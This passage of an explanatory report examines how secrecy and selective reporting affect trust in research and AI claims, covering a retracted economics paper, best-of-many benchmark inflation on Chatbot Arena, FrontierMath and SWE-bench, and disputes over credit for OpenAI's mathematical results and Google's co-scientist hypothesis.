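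In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research brought doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. The university reviewed the paper confidentially and announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site and from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rogers had submitted it. MIT said he was no longer at the university. It did not publish its findings, citing student privacy, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong with the data. Toner-Rogers did not publicly rebut the statement when it appeared.

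#### What economics journals ask for

Leading economics journals have rules for confidential data. Authors who publish with the American Economic Association must say at submission if they can't share their data. They must still publish their code and explain how another researcher could apply for access. They must also keep the data for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone who tries to reproduce the results. A data editor checks the files before publication and can ask someone who already has access to the data to rerun the analysis. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* also requires data and code, but its editors can exempt proprietary data.

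These rules would have helped only late in the process. Journals generally ask for the files once they are ready to accept a paper, and by then this one had been circulating for months. An exemption can also allow a paper to use data from an unnamed company. In 2025 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which used data from an unnamed software company. They found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 15%, and the paper remains in good standing. The two papers' descriptions of their sources alone would have given a reader little reason to trust one over the other.

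Unlike a reader, an editor can ask for the company's name in confidence and contact the company directly. This would establish that the company and the experiment exist, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the analysis.

### Where secrecy hid an error

Epic's secrecy hid a serious weakness in its sepsis alerts. Patients and hospitals relied on the alerts for years before an outside team published a large test. If Epic had published its definition of sepsis and the list of inputs along with its accuracy figure, a specialist could have spotted the problem by reading them.

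Secrecy mattered even more in the Toner-Rogers case, because it kept readers from finding out whether the data existed. Anyone who knew the company's name could have started an inquiry by calling the company.

Secrecy delayed the explanation of Google Flu Trends' errors but not their discovery. In 2009, health officials in New York could see within weeks that the estimates didn't match data from the city's emergency departments. Nobody has shown that the omissions about the breast-cancer model hid an error. Supplying the missing settings took nine months and a public complaint, and nobody able to run the same program on the same patients has confirmed or refuted the main result.

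The amount withheld was therefore a poor indicator of the harm. The most damaging omission from the materials paper was a single name, whereas Google withheld the code, the weights and part of the data for the breast-cancer model, and those omissions are not known to have hidden any error.

### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

These cases don't show that half of all secretive papers are wrong, because critics don't choose papers at random. They investigate results that are famous, look too good, or affect patients. Suppose that 1,000 papers withhold something important and that 100 of them are seriously wrong. If critics investigate 10% of the wrong papers, because those look odd, and 1% of the sound ones, they will examine 10 wrong papers and 9 sound ones. More than half of the papers they examine will be wrong, although the true rate is one in ten.

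Publication bias skews the sample further. When a hospital tests a vendor's model and finds that it works as advertised, the hospital has little reason to write a paper and journals have little reason to publish one.

The known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because they leave out errors that nobody detected. People could detect the failures of Flu Trends and the sepsis model because the CDC's figures and the hospital's records existed independently of the people who made the claims. Where no such records exist, an error can last indefinitely. Most prediction models in medicine get far less scrutiny than Epic's did, and few come with code. The problems with the materials paper would also have gone unnoticed if one reader hadn't known enough about materials science to be suspicious.

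No one can calculate whether the two biases cancel out. To estimate how often withheld data conceal a wrong result, researchers would have to choose papers at random, get confidential access to what was withheld, and report every outcome. The audit of 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers came close to this for code, but it could examine only what the authors had released.

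## How can true test scores mislead when the choice of tests is hidden?

Developers choose which scores to publish. The X-ray researchers who published only the best of their 20 runs reported a real score, but it overstated how well their method usually performed. How much such a score overstates performance depends partly on how many versions the developer tried, which readers often don't know.

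### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company builds 27 equally good versions of a chatbot. Each has a true rating of 1,300 points, but its score in any one test also depends on luck, such as which questions people happen to ask. If the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,320 on average. The company can truthfully publish that score, although every version's true rating is 1,300.

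A simple formula gives the size of the error:

published score − true score ≈ c(N) × σ

Here N is the number of equally good versions, σ is the standard deviation of the luck, and c(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies the same formula to auctions. Economists call the error the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

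Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the average gap between the highest and lowest of N draws, which is twice c(N). For other values of N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates c(N) as (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 2.00 for 27 versions.

| Versions tested | c(N) | False gain if σ is 10 points |
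|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Going from 10 to 100 versions adds only about 10 points, so a developer doesn't need many hidden tests to benefit.

The company picked its chatbot partly because it had been lucky. In a new test, with new questions and new judges, luck is as likely to hurt as to help, so the expected score is 1,300 again. If the company adds the new ratings to the old ones instead of replacing them, the error only shrinks. Once there are as many new ratings as old ones, 10 of the 20 extra points remain.

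Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 language model benchmarks. They ranked the models on half of a benchmark's tasks, rescored them on the other half, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The top model's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points.

If the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 will score about 28 points above the average version. By Arbuzov's formula for this case, about 14 of those points are luck and the other 14 are real. Testing many versions does find a better chatbot, but the winning score still exaggerates how good it is.

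### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that university researchers launched in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with a formula similar to the one used for chess players. Users prefer a model with a 20-point lead about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

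Developers could also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. They saw the results privately, and the public ranking showed only the models they later released.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much companies used this option in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and they disclose this. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 matchups and asked the competing models who their developers were. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 in a separate ranking for models that can interpret images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

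These counts are estimates because a model can misidentify its maker. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* refers to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they ran their own experiments on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of the gap between these versions may reflect a real difference in quality.

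Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score benefits from that noise.

#### How large was the gain?

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper lists a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions. Arena ran its own simulation with real votes and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each.

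The formula above makes these figures comparable. Dividing each gain by c(N) gives the implied spread of scores, and doubling that spread gives the gain from 27 versions.

| Basis of the estimate | Implied spread (standard deviation) | Gain from the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's simulation | 5 points | 10 points |
| Margins of error for Cohere's identical copies | 11 points | 21 points |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, 20 versions | 27 points | 53 points |

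The middle row assumes that the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals.

Arena has a good case against the highest figure. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation themselves, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. It also argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. But Arena's own figure of 11 points depends on 3,000 votes per model. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so after 1,000 votes the figure would be about 19 points.

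Even a gain of 10 to 20 points can change a model's rank, as Cohere's identical copies showed. How much Meta or Google gained is unknown, because the scores of their private versions and the true differences between them are not public.

#### Who got the data

Companies that tested more versions also received more of the questions users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7%. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the platform. This is close to Singh and colleagues' own total of 38.6% for all non-proprietary models, since they attribute 61.4% to proprietary ones. Arena was disputing a much smaller figure, which covered only models that are open in more than their weights.

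To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data and compared each with a Llama model of similar size. A language model judged the answers to 500 questions that Arena had selected from its users. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge exam did not improve, so the model had apparently learned what Arena's users ask and like without becoming more knowledgeable.

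Arena objected that the experiment did not test models on its live ranking, because no humans voted. Singh and colleagues answer that scores on the 500 questions closely track the human rankings. The experiment is good evidence that the data can help, but weak evidence about how many rating points a company gained from it.

### A different Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public model lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the one they had been voting on. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation and labeled it "experimental".

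Meta's score misled readers because they could not download the model that Meta submitted. The score could have been accurate for that model, and new votes might have confirmed it, so this case differs from choosing the luckiest of several equally good versions.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that the version on LM Arena was optimized for chat. Heise adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, but the organizers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's matchups and added the public version to the ranking, where it placed well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM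 Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

### What Arena requires now

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, with no retractions, and to limit how many private versions a company could test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. It argued that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the published rules had been unclear.

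Arena adopted a warning label instead. In December 2025 it was marking a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and it removed the label after 2,000 new votes. By April 2026 the label applied to any model that a company had first tested privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The October 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rule but doesn't give the number of new votes needed to remove the label.

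The label works well only if Arena drops the votes from the private test, and the rules don't specify whether it does. If a score includes 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of any false gain remains. Arena can drop old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 in four rankings using only votes from that month onward, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

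A rule adopted after the Llama 4 dispute requires developers who put a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. But readers still don't learn how many versions a company tried. By about its second anniversary, the site had run more than 300 private tests, compared with just over 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

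### FrontierMath

Companies needed the organizers' help to test privately on Arena, but a company that has a benchmark's questions and answers can test as many versions as it likes without anyone else knowing.

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a revised version of its paper.

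Epoch gave a fuller account in January 2025, after critics raised the matter online. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore use the problems to measure its progress during development, while its competitors could not.

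Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admits it should have done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with its contributors.

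Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would offer little reassurance, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

The promise also didn't cover another of the critics' worries, that a developer could use the problems to decide which version of a model to release without training on them. If a model's true success rate is 20%, its score on 300 problems has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best of 27 equally good versions could reach almost 25%. In practice, the gain in score would be smaller, because similar versions tend to solve the same problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but until Epoch's account in January 2025, neither company had told readers that OpenAI had the problems.

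#### What a holdout set can show

Epoch's remedy was a holdout set, test cases kept from the developer so that others can check a score independently. OpenAI was to receive the set's 50 problems without their solutions. Epoch was still preparing the set in January, so the December announcement did not use it.

A holdout set of 50 problems can detect cheating but not small exaggerations. A model with a true success rate of 25% would typically score within about six points of that. If o3 had memorized the solutions and could solve almost nothing else, its score on the holdout set would be close to zero. If its true success rate were 20% instead of 25%, the holdout set would probably not reveal the difference.

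A holdout set also becomes less reliable if the developer learns the score each time and adjusts the model in response, because the set then becomes another test for picking the best version. OpenAI was to own the holdout problems and see their text, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them, though doing so would have deliberately defeated the set's purpose.

#### What o3 scored later

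In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch used 290 problems and thought that OpenAI's 25% might come from an earlier set of 180. Even with so few problems, the gap between the two scores is about four times the standard deviation expected from chance, so chance alone can't explain it.

Epoch's possible explanations were that OpenAI had used more computing power per problem, better supporting tools, or a different set of problems. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles before the release, also said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products.

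Both scores may therefore be correct. The 25% showed what OpenAI could achieve with an expensive internal system, and the 10% showed what a customer could expect. People who saw only the first figure might reasonably have expected the product to match it.

### Scores with missing conditions

Reported scores on software tests have shown similar gaps from independent results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, mostly bug fixes, in which a model changes real software and automatic tests check the result. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who studies language technology, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran the benchmark on OpenAI's earlier model o1 and got a much lower score than the company had. Reiter concluded that OpenAI had changed the test conditions, which "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other companies' models meaningless.

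Sometimes a company discloses the test conditions, but people leave them out when they repeat the score. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It stated that it had used only the 477 of the 500 tasks that it had confirmed would run on its own systems. Two days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5% on all 500. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been 71.5%, below Claude's. Counting every missing task as a failure is harsh, but a gap of 0.4 points is too small to show which model did better.

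The number of attempts can matter more. In September 2025 Anthropic reported two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model solved 77.2% of the tasks in ordinary runs, and 82.0% when it made several attempts at each task and another program selected which one to submit. Anthropic explained the difference. A company that published only the 82% without explanation would appear to be almost five points ahead of a rival with an equally good model. (A mathematical proof is different, since it stays correct however many failed attempts came before it.)

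Xu and colleagues found that the top scores on SWE-bench Verified would be too high even if every company disclosed all its conditions, because the highest of many published scores also benefits from luck. Their snapshot of the ranking had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. To estimate the effect of luck, they repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, found the winner on each smaller set, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high.

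That correction is small, but many new records are smaller. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the best 13 entries. Halving the error would take about four times as many tasks.

### Standards for reporting scores

Xu and colleagues propose that ranking organizers publish a report, called RULER, alongside the raw scores. It would give a corrected score for each position, the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, and groups of models that the test cannot separate. Organizers could produce it from results they already have, without asking companies for anything.

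But RULER corrects only for the models that appear in the ranking. If a company tried 27 versions in private and entered one, the calculation would count only that one.

Arena has made progress on disclosing test conditions, though less on disclosing unreported attempts. Its 2026 entries often include how much reasoning a model was set to do, and some also include the software that ran it, so "GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh)" and a version running inside OpenAI's coding tool are separate entries. Arena also announces and explains changes to its scoring methods.

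*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments and charities pay for holdout tests under strict access controls and keep them outside the companies that build the models. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest that Epoch faced with FrontierMath. Readers would still not know how many versions a company had tried on its own tests, but a new test would remove most of the false gain from choosing the best one.

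Companies could easily report how many versions they tested. If Meta had published its Arena score with a note that it was the best of 27 versions, along with the spread of their scores, readers could have estimated how much of the lead was due to luck.

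## Can a result be trusted when the method behind it is secret?

Whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on where it came from, whereas a benchmark score depends on how the developer obtained it. A company can therefore publish a trustworthy theorem without revealing its model, prompts or training data. But companies seldom claim only that a theorem is true. They usually also state or imply that an AI found the proof without help and that the key idea is new, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

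| Claim | What a checker needs | Can the model stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | A complete proof | Yes |
| The machine found it unaided | Prompts, transcripts, number of attempts, any human feedback, and the material the model had seen | Only if someone trustworthy inspects the records |
| The key idea is new | A search of earlier work | Yes, unless the earlier work is unpublished |

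An episode from October 2025 shows how the first claim can hold while the third fails. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found the answers on the internet. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but Weil had claimed that the model solved the problems itself.

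### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. For example, a Lean file for the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even defines an even number as twice some whole number, and then states the theorem. The proof shows that if a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(j + k), which is again twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, from theorems already proved, or from a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

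The kernel applies the same rules to a proof by a student and a proof by a secret model. Anyone with the file can run the check on their own computer, because the file contains everything that the truth of the theorem depends on. Nobody has to know how many failed attempts came first. (Cryptographers can even show that they hold a valid proof without revealing it.)

A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the announcement suggests. If the file mistakenly defined every whole number as even, Lean would accept a proof of a worthless theorem. The reader also has to check the proof for gaps, since Lean lets authors insert a placeholder for a missing step or add their own axioms. Both are easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom the proof relies on.

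Checking the Lean statement takes expertise, but far less work than checking the proof. The official prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allows an outside force to act on the fluid, so an expert would want to know whether the Lean statement includes one.

### August 2026: old ideas in new theorems

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a language model it was about to release. Each solved or advanced a long-standing open problem. One result, on multicolor Ramsey numbers, resolved one of Erdős's problems, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI put the total computing cost at $2,000 and said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

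Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians who read OpenAI's nearly 250-page paper disputed the novelty of two results. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a box in 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He called the failure to credit earlier work systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

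The second disputed result concerned groups, the algebraic structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Astra proved that at least one group is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He argued that these papers showed people had been making progress. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new result "creative and at the same time elementary".

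Miller complained about the paper, while Fournier-Facio mainly blamed the publicity and thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas. OpenAI changed the wording of its press release, said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper.

Neither complaint casts doubt on the theorems. A new theorem often combines old ideas, and the combination can be an achievement. But readers who believed the press release would have overestimated how far the machine's results went beyond published work.

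Whether Miller's case amounts to misconduct is harder to decide. The US federal rules don't cover research that a company funds itself, and they count plagiarism as misconduct only if it is at least reckless. OpenAI's staff may not have known that the model's argument came from an earlier paper. That excuse was already weak by August, because mathematicians had warned publicly two months earlier that AI models often fail to cite the work they draw on. Anyone who publishes a model's proof without a thorough literature search is therefore taking a known risk.

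The search doesn't require the company to reveal anything about its model. Mathematicians cite whoever published an idea first, so credit doesn't depend on whether Astra had read Miller's paper or rediscovered the argument.

### September 2026: the Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question was whether the equations always describe smooth motion or can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI's system proved that they can blow up.

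According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the system consisted of 10,000 agents, which were copies of an AI model working largely on their own. The public could not use this model. The agents finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a readable version of the proof and the Lean file, so outsiders can check the theorem without access to the model.

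#### Buckmaster's questions

The dispute is about how OpenAI's system reached its result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. They used AI tools heavily, including OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, where they put all their drafts. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they had a breakthrough on August 15. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster revealed that they had shown that the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids without friction, can blow up.

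In his statement, Buckmaster said that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about the pair's work. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, adding that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI says it heard rumors on September 1 that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that the rumors partly inspired it to try its new model on all the open ones. The two sides agree on this but disagree about what else reached the model.

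| Possible influence | OpenAI's position | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rumors prompted the attempt | Acknowledged | None needed |
| Prompts passed on the pair's method | Denied | Every prompt, with its date |
| Training included the pair's Codex sessions | First "cannot rule out" indirect help from user data, then "impossible" for recent prompts | Records of the data used in training |

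The change in the last row took one day. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI first wrote that it was unlikely but possible that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the New York Times it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the project's earlier months.

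The two approaches may resemble each other simply because both sides built on forcing, a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. Buckmaster credits much of his success to their work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. He acknowledged that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but denied using their prompts or proofs.

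The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Even if OpenAI is right on every point, the rumors may have helped by suggesting that the problem was within reach. That help would be slight compared with the proof itself, but the word "unaided" would need qualifying. An independent evaluator with access to the prompts and training records could probably answer most of Buckmaster's questions without making them public.

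Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. A scientist who shares drafts with a company's model has to trust the company's account of what happens to those drafts, particularly if the company also competes in the same field.

### October 2026: 722 manuscripts

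In September, after mathematicians protested AI companies' conduct, OpenAI approached several of them about forming an external advisory board. Those mathematicians instead set up an independent board, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and free to speak publicly, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

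AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results, and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The recommendations that follow are for companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it and give talks in the usual way. If nobody fully understands it, the company should disclose how it obtained the result and help pay for the work of understanding it.

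A week later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. The company followed some recommendations more closely than others.

| AGMAI asked for | OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts | A statement that most results came from one prompt to one agent |
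| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time and cost | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |
| Lean proofs where possible | Lean proofs of many results |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it looks for alternatives |

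The statement about prompts comes from Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), and the total comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

Knowing that the model tried 4,000 problems makes its 372 results easier to interpret. It made progress on roughly 9% of them, which is remarkable for open research problems but very different from solving whatever it is given. This rate is still hard to compare with others, because the problems presumably varied in difficulty and some of the results may be partial. AGMAI therefore also asked companies to explain how they chose the problems.

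Ten summaries for 372 problems are too few to show how the model usually worked. Readers who want to know whether a particular proof borrowed from an earlier paper will mostly have to search the literature themselves. OpenAI promised better citations and clearer explanations in later releases. AGMAI had wanted companies to do that work before publishing, because otherwise mathematicians have to do it.

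OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Three flawed manuscripts out of 722 would be a very low rate, but people had had only a day to look for errors. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error before publication, so readers have good reason to be more cautious about manuscripts that lack one.

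On October 26 OpenAI announced three more discoveries, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which describes how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This time, the company asked outside experts to organize groups to study the results, and followed their advice on how to release them. In November it started a science blog, and *Our new blog for science* promises that posts will explain how to check the work and where a method falls short. These commitments are voluntary, like most of the disclosures described earlier, and they barely cover training data.

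### Tests and rules from mathematicians

One way to test whether an AI works unaided is to give it problems whose solutions have never been public. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tried this in a challenge called First Proof. They published ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own research, kept the answers encrypted for about a week, and barred entrants from giving the AI mathematical help.

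Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet* reports that, even with these precautions, two of the ten problems were not entirely new. A proof nearly identical to the solution of the ninth already existed, and an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof of the first. In the organizers' own trials, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. The correct proof of the ninth might therefore have come from the literature. The sketch of the first proof did not help, because the models could not fill in the gaps.

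The organizers also couldn't enforce the challenge's ban on human help. OpenAI entered its newest internal models, which had received "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and believed that six of the ten answers were probably correct. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, asked how anyone could judge how much of such an answer was human. Models have improved so much since February that the scores are out of date, but her question still applies. Companies could answer it by publishing complete transcripts or letting the organizers run the models themselves.

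A broader response came in June, before the summer's disputes. Sixteen mathematicians and other scholars wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. The declaration's main demands on disclosure are that researchers should:

- include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources they used;
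- take full responsibility for the correctness of the results and the completeness of the citations;
- actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and state in the paper if they could not credit them properly;
- publish in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.

The third demand applies to Miller's complaint. If OpenAI had followed it, the August paper would have cited his 2016 argument or warned readers that some credits might be missing. But the declaration doesn't ask for the number of failed attempts, and its signatories have no power over companies. The drafters acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. They ask collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else.

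They also warn that Lean does not remove every doubt, because people can make errors when they translate ordinary mathematics into code. A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October reached a compatible view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that experts in each subject guide the building of the shared libraries of definitions that formal proofs depend on.

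The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. To try to ensure that somebody understands each paper, the conference's experimental rules for 2027 allow authors to use AI but require a video with each submission in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. A video can show that an author understands a proof, but not who found it.

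### Google's co-scientist and the superbug hypothesis

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so results have to be checked by experiment. In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his team had studied for years without yet publishing the answer. The question was how one family of mobile DNA fragments, which can carry genes between bacteria, had spread to so many species.

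Penadés's team had worked out that the fragments build their own protective shells but take tails from viruses that infect bacteria. Since a virus's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, a fragment that uses tails from different viruses can reach different species. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was essentially the same as the team's finding. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no. News reports said an AI had solved in two days a superbug mystery that had taken scientists a decade.

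New Scientist then pointed out that the team had published part of the answer in a 2023 paper on how these fragments steal viral tails, and that the system's input included this paper. The system still had to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of different species. Penadés agreed that the pieces of the answer were already published and credited the system with putting them together.

The three claims are therefore not equally strong. The hypothesis is well supported, because the team's experiments had confirmed it independently of the AI. As far as anyone knows, the system did not see the unpublished answer, but it had help from a paper that contained half of it and from experts who knew which question to ask. Its idea was only partly new to the published literature. Comparing two days with a decade is also unfair to the scientists, who spent much of that decade doing the experiments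 that showed the idea was right.

Readers could work this out only because they knew the system's inputs. If Google had announced the hypothesis without naming them, outsiders could not have known that the system started from the 2023 paper, even though the paper was public.

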